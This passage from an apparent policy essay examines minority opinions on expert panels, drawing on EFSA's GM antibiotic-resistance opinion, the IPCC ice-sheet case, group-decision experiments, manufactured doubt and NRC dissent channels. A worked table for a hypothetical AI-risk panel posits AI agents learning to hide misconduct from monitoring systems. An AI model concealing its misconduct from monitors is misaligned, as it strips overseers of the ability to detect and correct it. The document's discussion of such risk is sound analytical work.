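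Publicity can also make members more cautious. Consultants who compared EFSA with ten other advisory bodies (EFSA, 2011) reported that some critics thought letting outside groups observe or comment made it harder for committee members to air differences openly. If these critics are right, a public vote may reveal disagreements that members already have but discourage them from exploring new ones. Holding the discussion in private and then making any dissent public avoids some of that problem.

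### Two dissents on antibiotic-resistance genes

In 2008 the European Commission asked EFSA about the antibiotic resistance genes used to make genetically modified (GM) plants. Breeders add one of these genes along with the trait they want, then expose the plant cells to the antibiotic. Only the cells that took up the new DNA survive. Critics feared that bacteria in the gut or the soil might pick up the resistance gene from the plant. One of the two genes under review, nptII, protects bacteria against kanamycin, a second-line drug for resistant tuberculosis.

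EFSA's *Consolidated presentation of the joint Scientific Opinion of the GMO and BIOHAZ* (2009) contains the full text of an opinion adopted in March 2009 by two 21-member panels, one for GM organisms and one for biological hazards. The panels found that nobody had shown an antibiotic resistance gene moving from plants to bacteria unless the bacteria already carried a matching stretch of DNA, and that resistance genes of the kind they assessed were already present in every environment researchers had investigated. They acknowledged limits in sampling and detection, but concluded that harm to health or the environment was "unlikely".

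Two members of the biological hazards panel objected to that conclusion. Christophe Nguyen-Thé accepted that transfer from plants to bacteria was unlikely, but argued that nobody could yet assess the harm if it did occur. He also argued that it would be "imprudent" to treat resistance to any antibiotic as having little relevance to human health. He proposed replacing the disputed sentence with two, one about the chance of transfer and the other about its consequences.

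Ivar Vågsholm called the report an excellent summary of current knowledge, but thought it did not support the conclusion. The experiments could not detect transfers rarer than about one in a billion per exposure. He estimated that a person's mouth contains about ten billion bacteria, so between zero and ten of them could pick up a resistance gene. If a billion people ate GM plants, the total could be anywhere from zero to ten billion. He recommended a combined statistical analysis of all the transfer studies to narrow this range.

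The calculation shows that a rate too low for the experiments to detect could still produce many transfers across a large population. His range starts at zero, so the calculation does not establish that any transfer happens. The joint opinion's appendix cites a much lower worst-case estimate of one newly resistant gut bacterium for every 380 people who eat GM tomatoes, which would still be about 2.6 million bacteria across a billion people. But the appendix also cites an estimate that each person already swallows 1.2 million kanamycin-resistant microorganisms a day, which makes the addition look negligible.

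The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a few additional resistant bacteria matter, and less about how often transfer happens. The panels stressed how common resistance already was, while Vågsholm argued that resistant bacteria, once fully viable, spread like any other contagious disease, and that breeders had alternatives to these genes. The appendix with the two dissents contains no reply from the majority, so readers have to work out for themselves where the two sides differ.

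The panels had also skipped the step of discussing the objections as minority opinions when they adopted the text. EFSA's executive director, Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle, pointed this out in a letter to the chairs in April 2009. She asked both panels to consider whether the objections required clarification or further work, and offered to arrange a joint discussion. The chairs replied that the panels had already considered the scientific issues extensively and that nothing more was needed. Their reply showed readers that the panels knew about the objections, but did not explain why the panels had rejected them.

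A note on the opinion's first page named both dissenting scientists and pointed to their statements in an appendix. EFSA's announcement in June mentioned that two members had expressed minority opinions on possible adverse effects, but left out their names and reasons. Agence Europe's *Antibiotic resistance genes unlike to harm health or environment, says EFSA* (2009) described this as the first time agreement had not been unanimous. Greenpeace used the dissent in *Disagreement in EFSA opinion puts future of BASF GM potato in doubt*, which called for a ban on a potato that contained nptII.

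The potato was Amflora, which the chemical company BASF had developed for industrial starch. The Commission authorised it in March 2010, and Hungary challenged the decision in court. *The General Court has annulled the Commission’s decisions* (General Court of the European Union, 2013) explains why Hungary won. Committees of national representatives were entitled to comment on the proposed authorisation, but the Commission had shown them only earlier drafts, not the revised ones with the 2009 opinion and its two dissents. The judges reasoned that the committees, already sharply divided, might have voted differently after reading the new opinion, because it and the dissents together expressed more uncertainty than EFSA's earlier opinions.

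Ehnert (2017), in *From Procrastination to Procedural Perfectionism*, points out that the judges raised the procedural fault on their own initiative and did not base the ruling on Hungary's criticism of the science. Vågsholm and Nguyen-Thé may therefore have been wrong about the risk, but their opinions still mattered legally because the judges counted them among what the national representatives should have seen before the Commission decided.

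### Ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report

Authors working on the IPCC's 2007 report could not agree to include a numerical projection of faster ice flow in Greenland and West Antarctica. Satellites had shown glaciers there speeding up, but the computer models of the time could not reproduce this.

They projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. The range included ice flowing into the sea at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003 but excluded any further acceleration, so Dang's short account, in which they left out the data on melting ice sheets altogether, needs qualifying. They added that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow grew in step with warming. They also wrote that they could not rule out larger values, and that they understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

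The description of the disagreement in the text could alert careful readers that something was missing, but it did little for readers who needed a number. A planner who took only the headline range would have designed a sea wall for 59 centimetres without knowing that the panel had declined to call this an upper limit.

According to De Pryck and Hulme, the climate scientist James Hansen blamed "scientific reticence", experts' reluctance to explore the more extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that governments now needed "a full exploration of uncertainty" more than consensus. They suggested that the IPCC publish an account of the range of views among its authors, emphasizing where they disagreed. Otherwise, nobody outside the author team could tell how many members expected a much larger rise.

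Caution was also reasonable because a number without a credible model behind it could easily have been wrong, and opponents of climate policy would have used any error against the whole report. These risks were a good reason to keep the faster melting out of the main range, but not a good reason to avoid printing it separately with a clear label.

Later reports moved towards that solution. In 2013 the IPCC included faster ice flow in its projections of sea-level rise, which ranged from 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a metre more. The 2021 report, which used a slightly different starting period, gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions. In that report the IPCC also warned, with "low confidence", that a rise approaching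 two metres could not be ruled out. The low-confidence projections drew partly on a structured expert judgment study that used Cooke's weighting method.

The 2021 format gives planners a number for the bad case, which the 2007 report lacked. It does not show who holds the more alarming view or how many experts share it. De Pryck and Hulme think expert elicitation could usefully have captured the disagreement in 2007. A signed minority opinion could also have done so, if one or two authors had been willing to defend an estimate and the rules had provided a place to print it.

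### Dang's proposal

Dang argues that when a scientific group cannot reach consensus, it should publish a minority report alongside the majority's. She leaves the form open because groups have different needs, but she insists that members sign both reports. She would use a separate report only for disagreements that the group cannot resolve in the main text.

One of her reasons is that a minority report would let a dissenting scientist stay on the project and get credit for the work. Many journals expect every author to endorse the whole paper, so a scientist who rejects the conclusion can usually only withdraw their name or leave the project.

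She also expects dissents to improve majority reports. The US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that an impressive dissent was the best way to make the justice writing for the majority refine and clarify the first draft. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, whom Dang cites, expects the same of scientific committees, since members who know that a colleague may publish an objection have a reason not to overstate their case. A dissent can improve a report even if few people outside the group read the dissent, but only if members exchange drafts before they finish. In the EFSA case, the panels adopted their text without discussing the minority opinions as such.

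Dang uses the Many Smiles Collaboration to answer the common worry that public dissent will damage group cohesion. In that project, 21 laboratories collected data from almost 4,000 people over several years to test whether facial expressions influence emotions. The organisers recruited both supporters and critics of the theory, and agreed in advance that dissenters could publish a supplement to the main paper. Nobody wrote a dissent, because members could describe their remaining disagreements in the main text. The organisers reported that the arrangement had made members more confident that they would get credit for their work whatever happened.

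Her other example is a programme of the US National Institutes of Health that convened expert panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013. The programme allowed minority statements, but its panels produced only three minority reports and more than 160 reports overall. This makes it unlikely that every panel with such a rule will splinter. However, the low number may mean that members usually agreed, or that few wanted to be the one who dissented.

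EFSA's health-claims panel shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. NutraIngredients' *Health claims chief* (2011) reports that the food company Danone wanted the panel to publish its members' dissents. The responsible official replied that there were none, since the panel had adopted every opinion by consensus. Under confidentiality rules like those of 2017, outsiders could not check whether members had agreed from the start or dropped their doubts later.

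Dang's reply to the worry about fringe reports is less convincing. She argues that groups whose members respond to reasons are unlikely to produce such reports, and that members can work out together which objections are legitimate. But her argument depends on someone having already chosen sensible members. It also lets the group decide which of its critics to take seriously, so a majority could dismiss a sound objection as fringe because it is unfamiliar. EFSA's approach is safer for dissenters because the majority cannot veto a panel member's minority opinion. The authority tries to keep out unreliable people earlier, by selecting members for scientific expertise and independence.

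Special interests could still capture the group, a risk known as elite capture. Dang thinks signatures and openness about the process deter this, but concedes they cannot prevent it. She adds that minority reports may not suit groups that special interests have already captured.

Readers can see from a signature who is responsible for a claim, but not who pays that person. EU law therefore requires EFSA's panel members to declare their interests every year and at each meeting, and the authority publishes the declarations. A body that prints a minority opinion could include the dissenter's declaration next to it, and the majority's declarations next to the majority opinion. Readers of an AI assessment could then see whether a dissenter, or several members of the majority, owned shares in an AI company.

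### The case for speaking with one voice

De Pryck and Hulme describe a traditional view that careful reasoning from the same evidence should lead everyone to the same conclusion. On this view, experts who disagree have not tried hard enough to reconcile their views, or personal bias has affected their judgment. Some of the IPCC's early leaders held similar views. In the foreword to part of the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, John Houghton mentioned "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate", but he presented the high degree of consensus as the reason to treat the report as authoritative.

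Competent scientists often draw different conclusions from the same evidence. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave 29 teams of analysts the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but defensible analytical choices. Disagreement on an expert panel therefore does not by itself show that anyone was careless or biased.

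A better practical argument for consensus is that it can give governments a common starting point for negotiation. For decades the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, and De Pryck and Hulme credit this range with anchoring the scientific side of the policy debate. If every author had published a separate figure, each government could have chosen the one it liked. A single text also avoids the delay and loss of trust that published dissent can cause.

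When a panel rests its authority on unanimity, one credible dissenter can discredit its whole report. De Pryck and Hulme point out that the IPCC's defenders and many of its critics share the assumption that proper science ends in unanimous agreement. If the IPCC had said from the start that nearly all its authors accepted a finding and a few did not, critics would have gained little by pointing to one of those few.

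The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a body that must always agree will tend to announce agreement before it exists. They consider a consensus more credible when members could have dissented, got a fair hearing, and still chose to let the conclusion stand as the group's position. Some members may continue to disagree privately, but they accept that the group has dealt with their objections fairly.

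EFSA's forms apply this idea, perhaps unintentionally. In March 2009, the GM panel issued a separate opinion about its earlier assessments of particular plants, with a standard first-page note that "0 members of the Panel" did not share the opinion. The note is more informative than a bare claim of consensus because the same form showed two dissenters on the joint opinion. It would be more informative still if readers knew that members could dissent without harming their chances of reappointment.

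On balance, the case for one voice justifies working hard to reach agreement and stating clearly what everyone accepts, but not leaving out a disagreement that could change the reader's decision. Dang is right that a majority report alone misinforms readers in that situation, though her evidence that minority reports are harmless comes from groups that hardly ever wrote one. Capture is a real danger, and the best protection is to publish the majority's answer alongside the dissent, so that readers can see why the other experts rejected it if it is weak.

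The ten experts on AI risk could follow this approach without writing two full reports. They could sign one text covering everything they agree on, which may be most of the assessment, and attach a short minority opinion on the disputed estimate.

### What a minority opinion should contain

EFSA's two dissenters stated exactly which sentence they rejected and what they would put in its place, so readers could see how far the disagreement went. Nguyen-Thé gave only a brief reason and no numbers, while Vågsholm gave a calculation and proposed a study but didn't state what result would have led him to accept the majority's conclusion. Neither statement came with a reply.

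A useful minority opinion therefore needs five fields: the claim it contests, the dissenter's own estimate, the reasons for it, the evidence that would change it, and the majority's reply. The table shows an example for the expert at 30%, using invented numbers and an invented test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim contested | "The probability that AI causes a catastrophe within five years is about 1%." (A catastrophe means at least one million deaths.) |
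| Estimate | 30%, with a plausible range of 5% to 50%. |
| Reasons | There is a 75% chance that widely used AI agents learn to hide misconduct from the systems that monitor them. If they do, there is an 80% chance that operators of critical infrastructure rely on them anyway. If that happens, there is a 50% chance of a failure that kills at least a million people. Multiplying the three gives 30%. |
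| Evidence that would change it | Within a year, outside evaluators test whether monitors catch at least 99% of planted attempts at concealment. The dissenter gives the monitors a 40% chance of passing, and would lower the estimate to 15% if they pass and raise it to 40% if they fail. |
| Majority's reply | The other nine members put the three steps at 40%, 25% and 10%, which gives 1%. They expect operators to keep manual controls and to contain most failures before they spread. They give the monitors an 80% chance of passing, and would move to 0.5% if they pass and 3% if they fail. |

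The first field should quote the disputed sentence and define its terms. If the two sides meant different things by "catastrophe", the drafters would discover that here and might not need a minority opinion.

The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of about two on whether agents will learn to hide misconduct, about three on whether operators will rely on them anyway, and five on whether a failure would kill a million people. The body would therefore probably learn most from specialists in power grids and hospitals, who know how failures spread, even though the dissenter's argument began with AI deception. Experts who cannot divide an estimate this way should give their reasons in words, since invented precision would mislead readers.

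The fourth field guards against either side explaining away an unwelcome result, as written predictions do in an adversarial collaboration. Each side's possible future estimates, weighted by probability, must also average to its present estimate. Here, the dissenter's 40% chance of moving to 15% and 60% chance of moving to 40% average to 30%, and the majority's figures average to 1%.

The test could also affect the decision. If the monitors failed, the majority's estimate would rise to 3%, and all ten experts would put the risk above the officials' 2% threshold for requiring a safeguard. If the monitors passed, the majority would estimate 0.5% and the dissenter 15%, which would still be on opposite sides of the threshold. Officials can learn from the form that the test is worth paying for, even though a pass would not settle the disagreement.

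The majority should write its reply before publication, and the dissenter should be able to correct any misreading of the minority position. Both sides need a length limit, so a single objection does not take over the report. Both should sign their statements and declare their interests.

The summary needs a sentence about the dissent, because many officials read nothing else. It could read: "Nine members put the risk at about 1%; one puts it at 30%, mainly because they think failures would be harder to contain." In its 2009 announcement, EFSA reported that two experts disagreed but did not explain why, and the IPCC's 2007 headline range included no figure for faster melting. In either case, a sentence with both estimates and the main reason for the difference would have helped readers.

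## Does dissent improve decisions, and how do readers react to it?

Minority opinions take time to write and may reduce readers' trust in the panel, so it matters whether dissent has measurable benefits. Psychologists have compared groups with and without a dissenter and mostly found that dissent helped the groups. Communication researchers have tested how people respond when experts disagree in public and found either mild distrust or no reaction.

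### Groups whose members know different things

Each member of an AI risk panel may know things the others do not, such as unpublished test results or how power grids fail. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups can use such knowledge badly. They gave all members some facts that made a weaker option look best, and divided the facts favouring the strongest option among the members. Only 18% of these groups chose the strongest option, compared with 83% of groups in which every member had all the facts. Stasser and Titus expected groups with two opposing factions to do better, but only 12% of those groups chose the strongest option, compared with 24% of groups whose members were all led by their information to favour the same weaker option.

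In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested the idea again with 135 groups of three students, who had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. In most groups, each member saw only part of this information, in which the best candidate had three good points and three bad ones and each rival had four good and two bad. After the students stated their preferences, the experimenters formed groups whose members already agreed or disagreed. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that the decision had to be unanimous.

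| Situation before the discussion | Groups | Share that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All members preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that disagreement improved group decisions even when every member started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed from the start made its choice without mentioning any facts. Dissent helped because it led groups to talk more about the best candidate, and a single dissenter was as useful as a three-way split.

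The evidence that dissent helps when everyone is wrong is fairly weak, since a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The experimenters also could not assign students to groups entirely at random. Students who spotted the best candidate from partial information may have been better judges in general, which could explain some of the 62%. Even in those groups, the member who was right gave way to the others 38% of the time. A panel that must agree on every word could lose a correct minority view in the same way.

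If these results carry over to the panel of ten, the expert at 30% could be useful even if the estimate is far too high, because the other nine would have to explain what they know. But the students were looking for an answer they knew existed, and they had no reputation to protect. Experts on a real panel may have defended their positions in print for years, and may work for competing companies. They also discuss the evidence for months, so they may exchange most of it even if nobody dissents. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect some benefit from dissent, but little idea of its size.

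### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A panel whose members all agree could appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's favoured conclusion regardless of their own view. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews, by Schwenk (1990) and Katzenstein (1996), which found that such techniques improve decisions. Schwenk's meta-analysis found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they received only an expert's recommendation. This shows that some criticism is better than none, but part of the benefit may come from structuring the discussion.

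The main alternative to devil's advocacy is dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates two opposing plans. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared the two techniques in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

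Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that a role-player can replace a real dissenter. In a 1983 experiment, she and Joel Wachtler asked people to find a simple figure hidden in complicated drawings. Participants who heard a minority propose an unusual answer then found more correct answers that nobody had mentioned, while those who heard a majority propose it tended to copy the majority.

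She later compared real and assigned dissenters in an experiment that Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes. Participants discussed how much compensation somebody should receive. Each saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low, and another argued for a high one. The researchers told some participants that the dissenter meant it and others that the dissenter had been asked to play devil's advocate. Although the arguments were identical, participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, while those who thought the dissent was real considered the case more broadly.

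One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by telling some participants the advocate's true opinion. The real dissenter still stimulated better thinking than any of the devil's advocates, including one who sincerely held the assigned view. A panel member who introduces a genuine objection with "let me play devil's advocate" may therefore weaken it.

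In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. No reply can change the role-player's mind, so colleagues have less reason to work out a good one. They may also feel they have dealt with the opposing view simply because someone has acted it out.

A German experiment with 201 employees and managers, conducted outside Nemeth's laboratory, gives some support to her findings. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Like Nemeth's studies, the experiment measured how people think or search, so it does not show that groups with a real dissenter make correct decisions more often than groups with an assigned one.

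If all ten members of a panel estimate a risk at 1%, the organisers would probably do better to recruit someone who believes it is 30% than to ask a member to argue for that figure. If they can't find a credible dissenter, an assigned critic is still worth having.

### How readers respond to uncertainty and to disagreement

A panel can publish its uncertainty as a single range or show readers that its experts disagree. Readers react very differently to the two, according to *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), which covered 48 papers reporting 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants. In 17 papers, people were less willing to believe or support a message after reading that scientists or findings conflicted. No paper found that conflict helped overall. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects in seven papers and negative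 effects in none.

Gustafson and Rice counted statistically significant results and did not calculate an average effect, and many of the experiments were very small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 studies with 62,895 participants and found much less contrast. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

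| What the message tells readers | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts or findings conflict | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| The figures are imprecise | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Some things are still unknown | +0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) |

These effects are small. A drop of 0.12 would move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 45th percentile. The estimate of how imprecision affects attitudes comes from only three comparisons, too few to show that ranges do more harm than disagreement. But the meta-analysis gives little support to the idea that a panel can protect its credibility by publishing a range and hiding the disagreement behind it.

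Studies of uncertainty alone mostly find little or no loss of trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect on trust in the source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the people who supplied it.

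Direct comparisons suggest that readers react somewhat worse to disagreement among experts than to uncertainty that the experts agree on. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Readers found the sources less credible when half the experts said that studies showed a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Zhu and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment with two bloggers. The effect of disagreement also depends on the subject. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested 2,247 Americans and found that disagreement had some negative effects for climate change, but none for the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

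In the experiment most relevant to policy, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) told respondents that different shares of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, agreed about an environmental policy. Even modest dissent reduced support. But according to Gustafson and Rice's review, more agreement increased support among people with high trust in scientists and reduced it among people with low trust, possibly because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion. A panel that suppresses its disagreements could therefore lose some of the readers it most needs to persuade.

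These experiments usually count a loss of belief or support as a negative effect, which makes sense for a campaign to persuade people to vaccinate their children. But readers of a risk assessment should become less confident in its main estimate when they learn that a qualified expert rejects it. The studies did not measure how much confidence the evidence justified, so researchers cannot use them to judge whether readers reacted well.

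The direction of the dissent may matter too. In climate debates, prominent dissenters usually say the danger is smaller than most scientists believe, so doubt about the consensus weakens the case for action. The tenth expert on the AI panel thinks the danger is greater, and officials who learn of that estimate may become more willing to require a safeguard. An AI panel therefore cannot infer from the climate results whether publishing a dissent would increase or reduce support for regulation.

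The effect on trust may also depend on when researchers measure it. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which people first read about the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines and then learned that it was lower than they had been told. Trust in a government representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had been told at first that the effectiveness was uncertain. Publishing a dissent might similarly limit a panel's loss of trust if the minority later turns out to be right. Most experiments would miss this benefit because they measure trust immediately after people read a single message.

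Most of these experiments also use invented communicators, as Dries and colleagues point out. Participants know nothing about these communicators, whereas governments have long experience of some expert bodies. Officials also read reports differently from the public. They may be used to conflicting advice, or may look for a reason to postpone a costly decision, and we cannot tell from these experiments which reaction is more common.

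### Studies about AI risk

The research group AI Impacts informally polled about 570 Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or severe loss of control, read one argument for concern, and estimated again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 left them unchanged. The researchers removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

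Counterarguments may reverse the effect of a warning, but the evidence is weak. The first poll was tiny, and the researchers did not check the data carefully. They also included a deliberately irrelevant argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants found it about as compelling as the real ones, so some of the measured change was probably noise.

The least persuasive argument in the polls was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. One commenter on the results suggested that this figure lowered participants' estimates, which had started at a median of 11%. If so, even an alarming expert estimate can reassure readers who expected worse. A panel that publishes estimates of 1% and 30% may likewise worry some readers and reassure others.

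*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people about their views before and after an event at Harvard University that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates of the risk and nobody lowered them. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all became less worried. People also became more confident in their views, even when their estimates stayed the same. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to the subject. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that an assessment body should test its wording on both.

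Neither study compared a report that included a minority opinion with the same report without one, the comparison an AI assessment body would most like to see. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving officials one of the two versions, asking what they would decide and why, and checking whether they understood how many experts held each view.

### Manufactured doubt

Companies have also exploited the appearance of disagreement. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and promised money for research. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry then funded research into other possible causes and promoted scientists who questioned the link with smoking. A 1969 industry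 memo included the words "Doubt is our product." Some of the research was sound, but the companies only needed the public to think the question was still open.

Opponents of climate laws later used a similar strategy. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) found in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* that Americans' support for climate policy was related to how much they thought scientists agreed. A survey cannot prove that one caused the other, but the experiment on environmental policy suggests the strategy can work.

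Readers often overlook a dissenter's vested interest. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 320 Australian students, online participants and members of the public. Participants read short news articles in which a critic disputed a scientist's claim. They trusted the scientist more if the critic worked in an unrelated field, but, apart from the students, they largely ignored whether the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Printing a dissenter's declaration of interests may help journalists and specialists, but it will probably not protect ordinary readers unless the majority explains why the interest matters.

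Philosophers have looked for a test that separates harmful dissent from the useful kind. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that some dissent damages research itself, because scientists waste time on repeated objections and become afraid to state their conclusions plainly. They consider dissent from an accepted claim harmful if it meets four conditions:

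- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards in the field.
- It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The producers and the public who bear these risks are largely different people.

The tobacco campaign fits well because wrongly rejecting the link between smoking and cancer led to deaths, and smokers bore the harm while the companies protected their sales. Much of the argument is about whether a particular study broke the field's standards. One known violation is using a strain of rats that barely responds to oestrogen to test whether a chemical acts like oestrogen.

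Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no such test is reliable. Scientists disagree about the proper standards, and good research sometimes departs from them. People with different values also disagree about which consequences are severe and how to share risks fairly. Tests based on motives are also unreliable, because dissenters can be right or wrong whatever their motives. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also warn that efforts to exclude harmful dissent can silence legitimate critics and increase the distrust that made the public receptive to bad arguments.

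A body that used the four conditions to decide which dissents to print would examine sceptics of AI risk much more strictly than alarmed experts. Suppose nine experts conclude that a new model is dangerous, and a scientist at the company that built it disagrees. Three of the conditions are already met, because a mistake could be severe, the objection favours the company, and the public would bear most of the harm. The dissent then counts as harmful if it also breaks the field's standards, and the nine could easily claim that it does, since methods for testing AI are still changing quickly. An expert who thinks the model is more dangerous than the others do would hardly ever be judged harmful, because that dissent favours the public over the company.

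De Melo-Martín and Intemann are persuasive on this point, at least for a small panel that chose its own members. An admission rule should depend on things both sides can check, such as whether the dissenter has signed, given reasons and declared any interests. Unlike Dang's proposal, such a rule would not require the group to agree on which objections are legitimate. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are still useful for the majority's reply, which can explain what standard the dissenting research broke and who would benefit if readers believed it.

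The rule can also limit the damage they describe. When a dissenter repeats an old objection without new evidence, the majority can simply refer to its earlier answer. The report should state how many members hold each view, because the tobacco companies profited from making a few doubters look like half of a divided profession. Some bad-faith dissents will still appear in the report, but that does less harm than leaving out a sound objection.

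## How do nuclear, space and intelligence agencies handle internal dissent?

Unlike outside experts on a scientific panel, who can sign a minority opinion and go back to their regular jobs, employees who object to their own agency's decision may have to challenge the person who decides on their promotion. Several US agencies have therefore set up dissent channels, formal routes through which staff can contest a decision and the agency must answer. The channels differ in who may use them, how quickly the agency answers, and whether it can go ahead in the meantime.

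### Two channels at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has one channel for dissent on draft documents and another for dissent on positions it has already adopted.

Staff who write or review an NRC document normally sign it to show that they agree. If the tenth expert worked there and disagreed with a draft that put a risk at 1%, they could use the agency's non-concurrence process (NRC, 2020). It allows an author, contributor or reviewer to refuse to sign and explain why on a form, usually after trying to settle the matter informally. If the dissenter asks for a written evaluation, a coordinator drafts a summary of the issues for the dissenter to correct, then describes how the agency has dealt with them. The file goes back to everyone on the sign-off list, and colleagues who had already agreed can change their minds.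 A senior manager, normally one level above the official who will sign the document, approves the response.

The official must normally wait for that approval to issue the document, and managers may not blame the dissenter for the delay. In rare cases the official can sign earlier, after coordinating with the head of the office that runs the process. The power to delay ends once the manager has responded. The agency can then publish the 1% figure over the expert's objection, and the expert must still do any work that follows from it.

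Under these rules, if a dissenter eventually agrees, the published document doesn't show that anyone objected, although the agency keeps the form. Staff can also ask to have their names removed from the sign-off list without filing anything. Their supervisor must tell the official why, but nobody has to evaluate the objection.

The second channel, the Differing Professional Opinion programme, is open to contractors as well as employees. Under the NRC's rules (2023), a panel, normally of three, reviews the objection, and one member comes from a list the dissenter may supply. The panel and the dissenter agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel must disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. Its report goes to the head of the responsible office or region, who can reject its advice but must explain the decision in writing. Employees, but not contractors, then have 15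 business days to appeal to the agency's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves.

The programme does not accept anonymous objections, but a manager can file one for an employee who wants to stay unnamed. Dissenters in either channel can ask the agency to publish the file, and management decides. When a disputed document goes to the commissioners, the dissent must go with it as an enclosure, though the document need not mention the dissent. Retaliation is a disciplinary offence, and staff who suspect it can complain to the agency's inspector general or to the US Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees.

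### Columbia and NASA's formal dissent process

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Shortly after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the impact on film the next day but could not see how much damage it had done.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle's wing in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out from colleagues who needed the pictures, found no formal requirement for them, and stopped the effort on 22 January. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers assessing the damage, drafted an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible".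 He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

His team had to estimate the damage without pictures, using a model that engineers had tested only on far smaller debris. On 24 January a manager gave Ham's team a brief oral summary, which left out most of the engineers' doubts and concluded that the impact did not endanger the flight.

The managers had some reason for confidence because foam had hit earlier shuttles without destroying one, and some of them thought nobody could repair a damaged wing in orbit anyway. But the Board found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. NASA later concluded in a study for the Board that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew if managers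 had learned of the damage early enough.

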